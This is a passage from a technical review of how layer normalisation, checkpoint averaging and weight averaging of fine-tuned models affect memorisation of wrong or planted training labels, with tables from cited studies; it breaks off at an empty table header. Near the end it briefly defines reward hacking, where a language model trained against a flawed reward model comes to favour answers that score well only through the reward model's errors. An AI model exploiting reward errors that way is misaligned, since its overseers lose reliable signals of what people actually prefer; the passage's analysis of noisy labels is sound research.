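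The largest activations can help the trainer find damaged inputs. For each BN layer, the trainer can list the images whose activations lie furthest from the channel's mean and look at them. Some will be rare but valid, like the masked faces that Horváth and Al-afandi found, and deleting those would make the model worse at recognising them. The trainer can remove files full of static and images with a repeated mark before the next run. Ordinary-looking photographs with wrong labels may not appear on the list, so the labels need a separate check.

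## Handling layer normalisation in transformers

*LayerNorm* (2024) points out that layer normalisation (LN) works even on a batch of one. LN therefore lacks the batch noise that is the main reason BN is called a regulariser. Any effect of LN on memorisation must come from the rescaling itself, its learned scale and shift, or its position in the network.

### Rescaling and placement

A transformer is a stack of blocks with two sub-layers each. Attention lets every token (in an image model, a patch of the image) draw on the other tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. A skip connection adds the input of each sub-layer to its output. If x is the input and F the sub-layer, the two usual arrangements are

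Pre-LN: y = x + F(LN(x))

Post-LN: y = LN(x + F(x)).

In a Pre-LN model, the skip path runs through all the blocks without normalisation, whereas in a Post-LN model everything passes through LN and its learned scale and shift. The original 2017 transformer and BERT are Post-LN. GPT-2, Llama and the common image transformers are Pre-LN, which trains more stably.

The rescaling also changes the gradients. *Understanding and Improving Layer Normalization* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2019) proves that LN without its scale and shift passes back a gradient whose mean across units is zero and whose spread is at most 1/σ times the incoming gradient's, where σ is the spread of the activations. If σ is 2, the gradient's spread is at least halved. But σ doesn't depend on the label, so the limit is the same whether a cat is labelled "cat" or "truck".

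Calculating gradients through layer normalisation's mean and spread matters a great deal for training in general. When Xu and colleagues kept the normalisation but treated the mean and spread as constants in the gradient calculation, an English–Vietnamese translation model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, fell from 31.6 to 27.7. A model with no normalisation scored 28.4.

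### Do the scale and shift cause overfitting?

Xu and colleagues thought that the learned gain and bias in layer normalisation can cause overfitting, because they are fitted to the training set and can't adjust to different inputs later. They trained models on eight datasets with and without these parameters. Removing them improved the result on four datasets, made no difference on two and made it slightly worse on two. The largest improvement was 1.3 points of accuracy, on a small set of film reviews. On two of the datasets, the model with the parameters had a lower training loss but a higher validation loss, which is the usual sign of overfitting.

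The effect is small and doesn't appear everywhere. *Correct Normalization Matters* (2020) repeated the comparison in networks that predict user clicks and found that the two versions performed about equally well. Neither paper added wrong labels to the training data, so their results concern ordinary overfitting.

### Removing the parameters when labels are wrong

Singhal and Kim tested 13 pretrained transformers on six datasets, three of text and three of images. They gave 1% of the training examples random false labels and fine-tuned each model until it fitted the whole training set. They then repeated the training without layer normalisation's scale and shift, but kept the normalisation itself. They used three seeds for each experiment and paired each model with one main dataset.

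In five of the six Post-LN models (BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa, ELECTRA and Longformer), memorisation fell, the models predicted many of the true labels instead, and test accuracy stayed stable apart from a slight drop in RoBERTa. In the Pre-LN models (GPT-2, GPT-Neo, Qwen2, a Pre-LN version of RoBERTa and three image transformers), test accuracy dropped and the models recovered few true labels.

Singhal and Kim chart most of these scores, but they give exact figures for BERT and GPT-Neo in some further runs on Emotions, a set of short texts each labelled with one of six feelings. Both models memorised every false label in every run with the parameters in place. The results without the parameters were as follows.

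| Run | Model | Test accuracy, with → without parameters | Memorised | Recovered | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% false labels | BERT (Post-LN) | 91.70% → 92.00% | 20.6% | 76.3% | 3.1% |
| | GPT-Neo (Pre-LN) | 91.35% → 84.85% | 66.9% | 16.6% | 16.6% |
| 5% false labels | BERT | 90.35% → 91.25% | 27.0% | 66.9% | 6.1% |
| | GPT-Neo | 90.35% → 82.60% | 67.5% | 11.0% | 21.5% |
| 1%, different optimiser (Muon) | BERT | 91.95% → 92.00% | 25.0% | 62.5% | 12.5% |
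| | GPT-Neo | 91.70% → 85.55% | 32.5% | 29.4% | 38.1% |
| 1%, label predicted as the next word | BERT | 92.14% → 91.95% | 28.1% | 60.6% | 11.3% |
| | GPT-Neo | 91.70% → 85.55% | 51.3% | 19.4% | 29.4% |

Singhal and Kim describe memorisation in Pre-LN models as persistent, but in GPT-Neo it fell by a third to two thirds. With the Muon optimiser, it fell almost as far as in BERT. The two models differed more clearly in what replaced the false labels. BERT mostly went back to the true ones, while GPT-Neo often gave a third label and also became worse on new text.

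The figures need some caution. GPT-Neo has identical test accuracies in the last two experiments, which may be a copying error. The scores all correspond to whole numbers of examples out of 160, 320 or 800, so they look like single runs rather than averages over three. Those totals are 1%, 2% and 5% of the 16,000 training texts, as the main description implies, but according to an appendix, only 1% of one class received false labels. The smallest dataset has 2,858 tweets, so even 1% of the whole set is only about 29 false labels, and a score near 50% would have a standard error of 9 points.

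### Is placement the cause?

All six Post-LN models were language models, because Singhal and Kim found no Post-LN image transformers in use. They also belong to the BERT family, which processes text in both directions, while the Pre-LN models GPT-2, GPT-Neo and Qwen2 process it from left to right. Differences between the Post-LN and Pre-LN results may therefore partly reflect the type of model rather than the placement of layer normalisation.

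The best-matched pair is RoBERTa and its Pre-LN version, both tested on the tweets. Removing all the layer normalisation parameters suppressed memorisation in RoBERTa but disrupted learning in the Pre-LN version. This supports placement as the cause, though the Pre-LN version has 24 layers and RoBERTa has 12. DistilBERT is an exception among the Post-LN models, because the removal only delayed its memorisation of the false labels.

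That delay leaves open whether the method selectively reduces memorisation of false labels or just slows learning. A model trained to 100% training accuracy has memorised every false label by definition, so almost any change that stops it getting there will appear to help. An earlier checkpoint of the same BERT run might have recovered as many true labels, but Singhal and Kim don't report that comparison. They do report that in ELECTRA, memorisation fell and recovery rose as training went on, which is hard to explain by delay alone.

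### Early layers and gradients

Singhal and Kim also removed the parameters from only the first, middle or last third of the layers. Removing them from the first third had the largest effect in both groups, reducing memorisation most in DeBERTa and damaging learning most in DeiT, an image transformer. In the Pre-LN RoBERTa, removing only the early parameters harmed accuracy but also suppressed memorisation, which removing them all did not.

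They explain this with the size of the loss gradient at the input to each LN. They average it over test examples to get a "learning" gradient and over the mislabelled training examples to get a "memorisation" gradient. The learning gradient was larger in every layer, and the ratio of learning to memorisation gradient was much higher in Pre-LN models. They conclude that LN mainly serves learning in those models, so removing its parameters harms learning. They describe the two gradients as comparable in size in Post-LN models, and conclude that LN there matters for memorisation but not for learning, so removing its parameters reduces memorisation and leaves learning intact.

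The ratio is weak evidence for this. A memorised example produces almost no gradient, because the prediction already matches the recorded label. If the model gives the false label a probability of 99%, the error for that label is 0.01, and at 99.9% it is 0.001. Further training can therefore raise the ratio tenfold without any change in what LN does. Pre-LN models also trained for 70 epochs and Post-LN models for 40, which could explain part of the difference.

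The evidence on early layers is better. Singhal and Kim prove that an upper bound on the gradient grows towards the first layer (for Post-LN, only if the sub-layers' outputs aren't too large), and the measured gradients follow the same trend. The gradient is concentrated in the first layer in Pre-LN models, but it declines gradually in Post-LN models, whose later layers may therefore compensate for a change in the early ones.

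### A simpler reason why Pre-LN models suffer

In a Pre-LN block, the output of LN goes only into the sub-layer, which begins with a weighted sum. A scale of 3 followed by a weight of 0.2 therefore has the same effect as a scale of 1 followed by a weight of 0.6. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) note in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that LN's scale and shift can be folded into neighbouring layers in this way, so a Pre-LN model can compute the same functions without these parameters.

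However, a pretrained model has learned its other weights to work with these parameters. Singhal and Kim removed the parameters before fine-tuning and do not describe folding them into the other weights. Without folding, the effective weight in this example would be 0.2 instead of the learned 0.6, and fine-tuning at their low learning rate of 0.00002 may not correct the difference. This would also explain why Xu and colleagues saw no such damage, since they built their Pre-LN translation models without the parameters from the start.

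Baroni and colleagues found something similar when they removed a different part of LN, the division by each token's standard deviation, from GPT-2. Removing it everywhere at once damaged the model beyond repair, but removing it one layer at a time, with fine-tuning in between, raised the loss on held-out web text by only 0.01 to 0.07 compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

Post-LN blocks differ because LN's output also travels along the skip path. The next sub-layer can't absorb the scale for both paths, so removing the scale restricts the network, which could plausibly limit memorisation. But the Post-LN models also lost pretrained values and mostly recovered, so the folding argument can't be the whole explanation.

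### Removing the whole layer

Doan and colleagues, who found that batch normalisation increases memorisation, also trained an image transformer with and without layer normalisation. For the version without it, they removed the entire layer, including the normalisation step. The table shows the share of false labels that each version fitted.

| Dataset | 1% false labels: with LN | Without LN | 5% false labels: with LN | Without LN |
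|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% | 5.5% | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| FashionMNIST | 99.3% | 5.5% | 99.5% | 15.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 25.9% | 99.9% | 21.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100% | 49.4% | 99.9% | 46.6% |

The differences are very large, but Doan and colleagues don't report how accurate the version without LN was on correctly labelled images. Transformers are hard to train without normalisation, so this one may have learned little. On MNIST, a network that ignored the false labels and recognised only half the digits would match 5.5% of those labels by chance. On CIFAR-100, fewer than about 1% would match by chance, so the network without LN did memorise nearly half the false labels, though the results varied widely between runs.

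This doesn't contradict Singhal and Kim, who removed only the scale and shift from their image transformers, kept the normalisation, and found that memorisation stayed high. Together, the results suggest that the normalisation step, more than the scale and shift, lets an image transformer fit its training labels so completely, whether right or wrong.

### RMSNorm and newer designs

Many current language models use RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean. *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026) names Qwen3 as an example and gives the formula as

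a′ⱼ = βⱼ · aⱼ / √((1/H) Σ aₖ² + ε),

where H is the number of units and βⱼ is a learned scale. There is no shift.

The only evidence on RMSNorm with wrong labels comes from Qwen2-0.5B, which Singhal and Kim tested on a set of news articles. As with the other Pre-LN models, removing RMSNorm's learned parameters lowered test accuracy throughout training and left memorisation high. One small model on one dataset is limited evidence, but there is no sign that RMSNorm is safer.

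A comparison without wrong labels supports the same conclusion. Verma (2026), in *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?*, trained small GPT-style models with LN and with RMSNorm, and the validation losses of the two types were within 0.7% of each other in every setting. One setting repeated a million tokens about 160 times, and the model with LN largely memorised them.

Verma mainly studies Dynamic Tanh, which replaces LN with a function that caps large activations. On the repeated million tokens, it raised the training loss from 0.12 to 2.47 and lowered the validation loss from 9.38 to 6.82, so it limited memorisation. On 118 million tokens, seen less than twice, it raised the validation loss from 3.63 to 4.31. LN with half the units dropped out reached about the same loss on that data, which suggests that Dynamic Tanh and this much dropout restrict the model to a similar degree. A Llama-style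 model with Dynamic Tanh also failed to train in two of six runs.

Kim, Lee and colleagues report in *Peri-LN* that several open models have begun to move away from both Pre-LN and Post-LN to other placements. The tests with wrong labels cover only the two older arrangements.

### What to do with a suspect dataset

For a pretrained Pre-LN model, including most current language models, it is sensible to leave LN alone and use other defences. Early checkpoints, weight decay and dropout are all easier to test than changes to LN. Becker and colleagues' penalty on random-label heads also worked in an image transformer trained on ImageNet with 10% false labels. It lowered the fit to those labels while the fit to correct ones stayed high, and test accuracy peaked at a penalty strength that clearly suppressed the false labels.

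Choosing a Post-LN model for its placement would achieve nothing by itself, since BERT memorised every false label while its LN parameters were in place. But someone who is already fine-tuning a BERT-style classifier on doubtful labels can try removing them cheaply:

1. Set the scale to 1 and the shift to 0 in the first third of the layers, and freeze them there.
2. Fine-tune, saving checkpoints throughout, and do the same with an unmodified model.
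3. Compare checkpoints that fit the same share of correct labels, using the memorisation, recovery and random-prediction scores.
4. If the early layers help, repeat with all of them.

A Pre-LN model needs an extra step at the start, folding the old scale and shift into the next layer so that the model's behaviour is initially unchanged. Whether that would reduce memorisation is untested, and there is less reason to expect it to, because the model can still express everything it could before folding. Singhal and Kim used only random errors, so either trial should also include some real errors.

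## Averaging the weights of one training run

Weight averaging leaves training itself unchanged, so corrupted examples affect the network's weights during training as much as they would without it. Averaging can only change how much of that effect remains in the final model.

### What cancels and what stays

Take a model with a single weight w that estimates the mean of a dataset. 90% of the values are 0, and an attacker has planted the other 10% at 10. At each step, SGD draws one value x and lowers the loss ½(w − x)² with a learning rate of 0.1:

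w ← w + 0.1 · (x − w).

The right answer is 0, but the best fit to this data is its mean, which is 1. The weight doesn't settle at 1 either, because a genuine value moves it from 1 to 0.9 and a planted one moves it to 1.9. The data have a variance of 9, so the variance v of the weight levels off where v = 0.9²·v + 0.1²·9, which gives v ≈ 0.47. At a random late step, the weight is typically about 0.7 away from 1.

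The mean of w over 10,000 steps is much steadier. It is almost the same as the mean of the 10,000 values drawn, so its standard error is √(9/10,000) = 0.03. Averaging removes nearly all of the random scatter but none of the bias, so the estimate is reliably close to 1 when the true value is 0.

If half of the bad values were at 10 and half at −10, their errors would cancel in the best fit, which would be 0. The average would be within about 0.03 of that, but averaging would remove only the extra scatter the errors cause.

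*MaP* (2025) applies the same reasoning to language models. It treats each checkpoint as an ideal set of weights plus random noise, so averaging N checkpoints divides the noise variance by N if the noise is independent between checkpoints. Weights from neighbouring steps are far from independent. In the example, averaging 10,000 consecutive steps reduces the variance only as much as averaging about 530 independent ones would, so averaging widely spaced checkpoints loses little.

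A lower learning rate also reduces scatter. In the example, an EMA with a decay of α = 0.999 leaves the weight about 0.07 away from 1. Cutting the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 without averaging does the same. Both methods leave the weight near the same wrong answer. If averaging protects a real network better than a low learning rate does, the reason must be something this one-weight model lacks.

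### An average that acts like a penalty

One kind of average does change the answer. Neu and Rosasco (2018), in *Iterate averaging as regularization for stochastic gradient descent*, studied linear regression with a constant learning rate η and gave the weights wₜ from step t a share that shrinks geometrically:

w̃ = Σ (1 − ηλ)ᵗ wₜ / Σ (1 − ηλ)ᵗ.

This is the plain average when λ = 0, and a larger λ makes the early steps count for more. Neu and Rosasco prove that if the run starts from zero, the expected value of this average approaches the solution of ridge regression, which is least squares with an added penalty of λ‖w‖².

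The penalty arises because the weights start at zero and move at different speeds. A weight on a feature that varies a lot gets a strong gradient and reaches its final value quickly, while a weight on a rare feature stays close to zero during the early steps that dominate the average. As with ordinary weight decay, this makes it harder for the model to fit a single odd example through a feature that only that example has.

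The penalty shrinks the estimate toward zero regardless of which values are false. In the one-weight example, λ = 1 pulls the expected estimate from 1 to about 0.5, which is closer to the truth only because the true value is zero. If the genuine values were 5 and the planted ones 15, the best fit would be 6 and the penalised estimate about 3, which is further from 5.

The result also doesn't apply to the averages in common use. An EMA gives the newest weights the largest share, which is the reverse of this scheme. The match with ridge regression holds only on average over many runs, since a large λ lets a few early steps dominate and can increase the variance. *Obtaining Adjustable Regularization for Free via Iterate Averaging* (2020) extends the analysis to other optimisers and losses, but Morales-Brotons and colleagues point out that theories of this kind assume a bowl-shaped loss, which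 deep networks don't have. The scheme is useful in practice because a single stored run gives the solutions for a range of penalties.

### Why a high learning rate helps

A deep network's loss has many minima, and the learning rate η affects which of them gradient descent can reach. If the loss has curvature h in some direction, a gradient step multiplies the distance to the minimum in that direction by 1 − ηh. With η = 0.1 and h = 5, each step halves the distance. With h = 30 the factor is −2, so each step overshoots and lands twice as far away on the other side. Gradient descent can therefore settle only where the curvature is at most 2/η.

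A large learning rate can stop gradient descent from memorising noisy labels. In *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*, Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied two-layer networks that predict a number from a single input. To pass through every noisy training point, the network's output has to bend abruptly many times, which requires a very sharp minimum. They prove that gradient descent can't settle in such a minimum unless the learning rate is at most on the order of 1/n² for n examples, however large the network is. Their analysis uses the whole dataset at every step, so the result doesn't depend on random noise from small batches.

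The proof covers only this simple case, but image classifiers behave similarly. *Joint Optimization Framework for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2018) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with wrong labels for 120 epochs. At a learning rate of 0.02, test accuracy rose and then fell as the network fitted the wrong labels, while at 0.2 it stayed high. In a longer run that started at 0.2 and cut the rate tenfold twice, the network eventually fitted the wrong labels even when the noise rate was 90%. *Unleashing the Potential of Regularization Strategies in Learning with Noisy Labels* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern on CIFAR-100 with 80% symmetric noise. At a learning rate of 0.1, the loss on correctly labelled images fell while the loss on mislabelled ones stayed high.

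A high learning rate keeps the model from learning wrong labels but leaves its weights scattered. Lowering the rate reduces the scatter, but the model then learns the wrong labels. Averaging the weights removes the scatter while the rate is still high. In a simple calculation in *Terminal Shrinkage Averaging Reveals a Schedule-Estimator Interaction in LLM Pretraining* (Ousherovitch and Wang, 2026), averaging the weights from before and after a single noisy step doubles the best size for that step.

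Rolnick and colleagues found that the best learning rate falls as label noise rises, which seems to suggest the opposite. The difference may arise because wrong labels make the gradients noisier, and without averaging the trainer has to lower the rate to compensate.

### Human labels with 40% errors

Morales-Brotons and colleagues ran the main test of this idea. They trained a 34-layer ResNet on the worst set of human labels for CIFAR-10 and on the human labels for CIFAR-100. In each set, about 40% of the labels are wrong. Each run lasted 200 epochs and used SGD with momentum, cosine learning-rate decay and no data augmentation. They kept an EMA of the weights during training, stopped it at the epoch with the best validation accuracy and tested it on clean labels. They averaged the results over three runs.

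| Method | CIFAR-10N test accuracy | CIFAR-100N test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PES (semi) | 92.68% | 70.36% |
| DivideMix | 92.56% | 71.13% |
| ELR+ | 91.09% | 66.70% |
| **EMA** | **86.71%** | **65.15%** |
| CAL | 85.36% | 61.73% |
| Co-teaching | 83.83% | 60.30% |
| ELR | 83.58% | 58.94% |
| Standard training | 77.69% | 55.50% |

The other figures come from the public leaderboard for these datasets. EMA scored 9.0 points higher than standard training on CIFAR-10N and 9.7 points higher on CIFAR-100N. It beat several methods designed to handle wrong labels, but the best such methods scored about six points higher than EMA on each dataset. Most of these top methods train two networks and correct suspect labels during training.

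The gains with corrupted labels were much larger than with clean ones. With the original labels, EMA improved an 18-layer ResNet by 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.9 on CIFAR-100. SWA did about as well, so the choice between the two averages seems to matter little on clean labels.

Morales-Brotons and colleagues also measured memorisation on CIFAR-100N. When the EMA fitted 90% of the correct labels, at epoch 99, it fitted 28.8% of the wrong ones. The ordinary weights reached 90% only at epoch 142, when they fitted 68.2% of the wrong labels. Since both had fitted the same share of correct labels, this is good evidence that the EMA selectively resisted wrong ones. Some of the 28.8% may come from learning the annotators' habits rather than from memorisation.

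The EMA's test accuracy peaked around epoch 100, when the learning rate was about 0.4, but by the end of the run it had fallen to 55.5%, the same as the ordinary weights. To find out whether longer training or the falling learning rate was responsible, Morales-Brotons and colleagues repeated the run but held the rate constant after the best epoch, and the averaged model no longer overfitted. Training for more epochs at the high rate therefore didn't cause the memorisation, which came with the decay of the learning rate.

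By epoch 200, the weights from epoch 50 contribute almost nothing to an EMA with a window of 20 epochs. If the ordinary weights have memorised the wrong labels throughout that window, their average has too. This casts doubt on another explanation for why averaging works, Kang and colleagues' suggestion that an EMA preserves what the network learned early on, before it fitted the wrong labels.

Kang and colleagues combined an EMA with strong data augmentation and a learning rate that stays high and then drops suddenly to 1% of its value. On CIFAR-100 with 40% symmetric noise, accuracy rose from 52.5% to 70.2%. With 40% of the labels moved to the next class, a much more consistent error, it rose from 44.5% to 66.8%. These figures don't show how much the EMA contributed.

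### How much of the gain is early stopping?

The EMA in the table stopped about halfway through the run, so the improvement may have come from stopping early, with averaging adding little. Results on the two datasets support different conclusions about this.

On CIFAR-100N, only the combination of averaging and early stopping improved accuracy. Stopping early didn't help the ordinary weights, because their best checkpoint, at about 55.5%, came at the end of training. Halfway through, the network had memorised less, but its weights were so scattered that its accuracy was lower. Averaging without early stopping didn't help either, since the exponential moving average (EMA) of the weights also finished at 55.5%.

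On CIFAR-10N, early stopping accounts for more than half of the gap between the ordinary weights and their exponential moving average (EMA). With 80% of the training data, the ordinary weights scored 66.2% on held-out images at the end of the run, 19 points below the EMA's 85.5% at its best epoch. When Morales-Brotons and colleagues trained on all the data and stopped the ordinary run between epochs 111 and 118, it reached 78.1% on the test set. The EMA scored 86.7%, still about nine points higher. The estimate of early stopping's share is rough because the two comparisons use different amounts of training data.

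They didn't test a stronger alternative to averaging on these labels, which is to stop at epoch 100 and reduce the learning rate to zero over the next few epochs. This would also remove the scatter, but the network might or might not have time to memorise many wrong labels during the decay. On clean data, Ajroldi and colleagues found that the average from a long run closely tracks the performance of a separate run with a shorter decay schedule. A test of whether averaging itself resists the errors in a particular dataset should therefore include a run with a short decay.

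Morales-Brotons and colleagues appear to have used clean labels to choose the epoch for early stopping, because their model could not score 85% on held-out images if 40% of those images' labels were wrong. Someone with no clean labels would have to choose the epoch using noisy ones, which is riskier when human annotators made the errors.

### Predictions on wrong labels are less stable

Comparing averaged and ordinary weights at the same epoch removes any advantage from stopping earlier. In *Post-Hoc Reversal*, Ranjan, Garg and colleagues (2024) made this comparison with an 18-layer ResNet on the worst labels of CIFAR-10N. They used a uniform average of the weights from the end of every epoch so far, including the first ones, which SWA normally leaves out.

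For much of the run, the averaged network fitted more of the correct training labels and fewer of the wrong ones than the ordinary network did. Slower learning would have lowered both numbers, so this is the best evidence that averaging itself is selective.

The example with one weight suggests why. From one epoch to the next, the network changed its prediction about twice as often on mislabelled images as on correctly labelled ones. Whatever pushes a mislabelled cat towards "truck" in one epoch has often gone by the next, so it behaves like scatter and tends to cancel, while the features that cats share keep pulling the same way. The analogy is loose, because averaging weights isn't the same as averaging predictions, but it also suggests that averaging won't remove consistent errors, since they pull steadily too.

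### Choosing the checkpoint after averaging

Many people pick the best ordinary checkpoint first and average afterwards. Ranjan and colleagues show that this can stop a run much too early. On the worst CIFAR-10N labels, the ordinary network's test error was lowest around epoch 5 and then rose, while the averaged network kept improving until about epoch 50. They call this post-hoc reversal.

The table gives the test errors for two ways of choosing the last epoch to include in the average. One chooses the epoch at which the ordinary weights do best on validation data, and the other chooses the epoch at which the averaged weights do best.

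| Labels | Share wrong | No averaging | Epoch chosen before averaging | Epoch chosen after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original | About 0% | 9.75% | 9.09% | 9.10% |
| CIFAR-10N, majority vote | 9% | 19.20% | 17.08% | 16.95% |
| CIFAR-10N, one annotator | 17% | 28.63% | 27.13% | 24.84% |
| CIFAR-10N, worst | 40% | 46.84% | 46.12% | 44.14% |
| CIFAR-100N | 40% | 58.68% | 54.94% | 53.18% |

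The validation and test labels contain the same kind of errors as the training labels, so these figures aren't comparable with those of Morales-Brotons and colleagues. On the worst labels, even a perfect classifier would have an error of about 40%, so a drop from 46.8% to 44.1% is larger than it looks. A model can also lower its measured error by repeating human mistakes, so part of the improvement may not be real.

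Choosing after averaging made no difference on clean labels but a clear one on most of the noisy ones. The same applies to other settings. On satellite photographs sorted into 62 kinds of land use, a constant learning rate gave the worst ordinary network but the best averaged one, so comparing learning-rate schedules before averaging would have led to rejecting the best option.

### Setting up the average

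An EMA has one main setting, the decay α, which is easiest to choose as a window of about 1/(1 − α) updates. Weights from that many updates ago count a little over a third as much as the newest ones. Updating the average only every T steps saves time, and Morales-Brotons and colleagues found no difference in results between T = 1 and T = 16. But the decay must then change from α to αᵀ, or the window becomes T times as long. The table converts the values they used. The last column assumes 50,000 training images in batches of 128, or 391 steps per epoch.

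| α, updating every 16 steps | Same decay, updating every step | Window in steps | Window in epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.968 | 0.998 | 500 | 1.3 |
| 0.984 | 0.999 | 1,000 | 2.6 |
| 0.992 | 0.9995 | 2,000 | 5 |
| 0.996 | 0.99975 | 4,000 | 10 |
| 0.998 | 0.999875 | 8,000 | 20 |

A value of α copied from another experiment can be badly wrong for a dataset of a different size. With batches of 32, an α of 0.999 covers more than six epochs if the dataset has 5,000 examples, but only about a thirtieth of an epoch if it has a million.

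Studies differ on the best window length. Ajroldi and colleagues found that a window of about 1% of the run, which would be two epochs out of 200, worked well across their seven tasks. They were measuring how quickly a model reached a target score, and a long window delays that by including outdated weights. In Morales-Brotons and colleagues' runs on clean CIFAR-100, the longest window did best, with 79.1% accuracy compared with 78.0% for the shortest. Neither comparison used wrong labels.

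There is no need to settle the question in advance, because one run can maintain several averages. Each needs only one more copy of the weights, about 90 MB for a 50-layer ResNet. A workable procedure is:

1. Start from a learning rate tuned for ordinary training, and let it fall smoothly. The run then passes through every rate on the way down, and the validation scores show where averaging works best.
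2. Keep about five EMAs with windows from one epoch to 20. In the first few hundred updates, use a smaller decay so that the random starting weights fade quickly. Morales-Brotons and colleagues used the smaller of α and (t + 1)/(t + 10) at update t.
3. After each epoch, score every average on the validation set, along with the ordinary weights.
4. Keep the average with the best score, and don't stop the run just because the ordinary weights are getting worse.
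5. If the network uses batch normalisation (BN), recompute its stored statistics for the chosen average.
6. Compare the result with the best ordinary checkpoint and with a run that ends in a short decay, using known false labels to measure memorisation.

Step 5 matters because averaging changes the spread of the activations. Suppose two checkpoints have weights u + e and u − e, where e is random scatter, and u and e have length 1 and are at right angles. If the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1, each checkpoint's activations have variance 2. Averaging the weights cancels e, so the variance falls to 1. If BN still divides by the old standard deviation, the activations come out about 30% too small, and this can happen in every layer.

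In Morales-Brotons and colleagues' tests, the longest windows failed completely with a running average of the old statistics but recovered fully with recomputed ones. On CIFAR-100N, the longest window with recomputed statistics scored 65.15%, compared with 64.18% for the best average without recomputation. To save time, they chose the stopping epoch without recomputing, then recomputed once at the end. This can stop training slightly too early for a long window, since the longest window peaked at epoch 166 on clean CIFAR-100 and the shortest at epoch 137. A compromise is to recompute the statistics on a few thousand checked images at each evaluation.

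Once the learning rate has fallen to nearly zero, the weights barely change, so an average of checkpoints from the end of the run is almost identical to the last checkpoint. Averaging them is therefore unlikely to undo memorisation. The trainer needs checkpoints from when the rate was still high.

### Averaging in language-model pretraining

Ajroldi and colleagues found that averaging saved computing time, but it improved final scores only slightly when the learning rate decayed to zero. Replacing the decay with averaging gave worse results on almost every task. Their datasets had no added corruption.

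Developers of large language models have had more success averaging checkpoints at high learning rates. In *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025), ByteDance's Seed team averaged checkpoints from constant-rate runs of models with up to 200 billion parameters. Averaging raised a 100-billion-parameter model's score on a set of programming problems from 54.3 to 61.6. For a smaller model, averaging at a constant rate roughly matched lowering the rate over 250 billion tokens. The team usually averaged ten checkpoints, spaced from 4 billion tokens apart for a 7-billion-parameter model to about 80 billion for the 100-billion-parameter one. Early in training, wide spacing made the average worse than the latest checkpoint.

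The kind of average matters less than its timing. The Seed team found little difference between uniform and exponential weighting late in training, though *Extra-Merge* (2026) reports the lowest and steadiest loss with uniform weighting. Ousherovitch and Wang got the best results from a mixture of 40% average and 60% last checkpoint, while the full average was slightly worse than the last checkpoint alone. They attribute this to lag, because including older checkpoints makes the average worse while the model is still improving. When they kept the final learning rate at 15% of its peak instead of 5%, the mixture improved even though the last checkpoint got worse.

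Some released models also use weight averaging. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the published base model is an average of the last six checkpoints, with more weight on the newest. Averaging doesn't always help. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports that several averages were tried after lowering the learning rate, and none was better across the board than the checkpoint already chosen.

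None of these comparisons added false or planted text, so they don't directly test whether averaging protects against it. In a single pass over the data, it would probably give little protection. Each checkpoint is the starting weights plus all the updates so far, so an average counts each update according to the share of checkpoints that came after it. With six equally weighted checkpoints, text used between the fifth and the sixth has a sixth of its usual effect, whether it is true or false. Text used before the first checkpoint has its full effect, and for A.X K2 that is everything except roughly the last 8 billion tokens.

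Fine-tuning for several epochs is closer to the image experiments, because the model sees the same examples again while its weights are being averaged. Ranjan and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on a set of chat conversations and found post-hoc reversal there too: between the first and second epochs, the ordinary model got worse at predicting held-out replies while the averaged one improved. The noise in that data came mainly from prompts having many acceptable replies, and Ranjan and colleagues didn't add wrong answers. Someone fine-tuning on suspect text could run a small test of this by adding a few hundred known errors.

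## Averaging separately trained models

Averaging checkpoints from one run can't remove an error they all share. Averaging the weights from several runs might remove more errors, because models trained on the data in different orders may memorise different wrong labels. A prediction ensemble can also exploit those differences, but it takes more compute to run. However, averaging weights usually produces a useless model unless all the runs started from the same pretrained model.

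### Why the runs need a shared start

A tiny network can tell cats from trucks with two hidden units. In training run A, unit 1 responds to ears and unit 2 to wheels, and the output is unit 1 minus unit 2. In run B, the units' roles are swapped, so the output is unit 2 minus unit 1. The two networks give identical answers. Averaging their weights produces a network in which each unit responds half to ears and half to wheels, and both output weights are (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so the output is zero for every picture.

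Large networks have thousands of interchangeable units, and two runs trained from scratch can arrange them differently. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, note that averaging such runs fails even when they start from the same random weights. Runs fine-tuned from the same pretrained model start with the same features, and fine-tuning usually moves the weights only a little, so each unit does roughly the same job in every run.

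The property that averaging needs is called linear mode connectivity. If φ₁ and φ₂ are two sets of fine-tuned weights, then for every λ between 0 and 1

Acc((1 − λ)φ₁ + λφ₂) ≥ (1 − λ) · Acc(φ₁) + λ · Acc(φ₂),

where Acc is accuracy on test data. The check at λ = ½ takes minutes. If two models with 76% accuracy average to one with 60%, they aren't compatible. Fine-tuning often adds a new output layer, which also has to match. Ramé and colleagues trained that layer once, with the rest of the network frozen, and gave every run the same copy.

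### Reward models and their labels

They tested averaging on reward models, which developers use to train language models towards answers that people prefer. A reward model reads a prompt x and an answer y and gives a score r(x, y). Its training data are pairs of answers, each with a label for the better one, chosen by a person or by another AI model. The usual loss for a pair is

−log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)),

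where y₊ is the preferred answer and σ(d) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ) turns a difference in scores into a probability. A lead of one point means a 73% chance of being the better answer. Swapping a label reverses the sign of the difference, so training pushes the two scores the wrong way.

Preference labels are noisy even when nobody tampers with them. The labellers for OpenAI's InstructGPT agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, and tired labellers may choose the longer or more polite answer. Errors in the reward model matter because training a language model to raise its reward score will reinforce answers that score well only because of those errors, which is known as reward hacking.

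### A quarter of the labels swapped

Ramé and colleagues fine-tuned small reward models on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, labelled by a large language model instead of humans. They varied the data order between runs, and sometimes also the learning rate, the dropout rate or the fine-tuning checkpoint from which a run started. They swapped 25% of the training labels at random and compared the weight average of two models with a prediction ensemble of the same two.

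| Data | Approximate accuracy, main pair of models | Weight average compared with ensemble |
|---|---|---|
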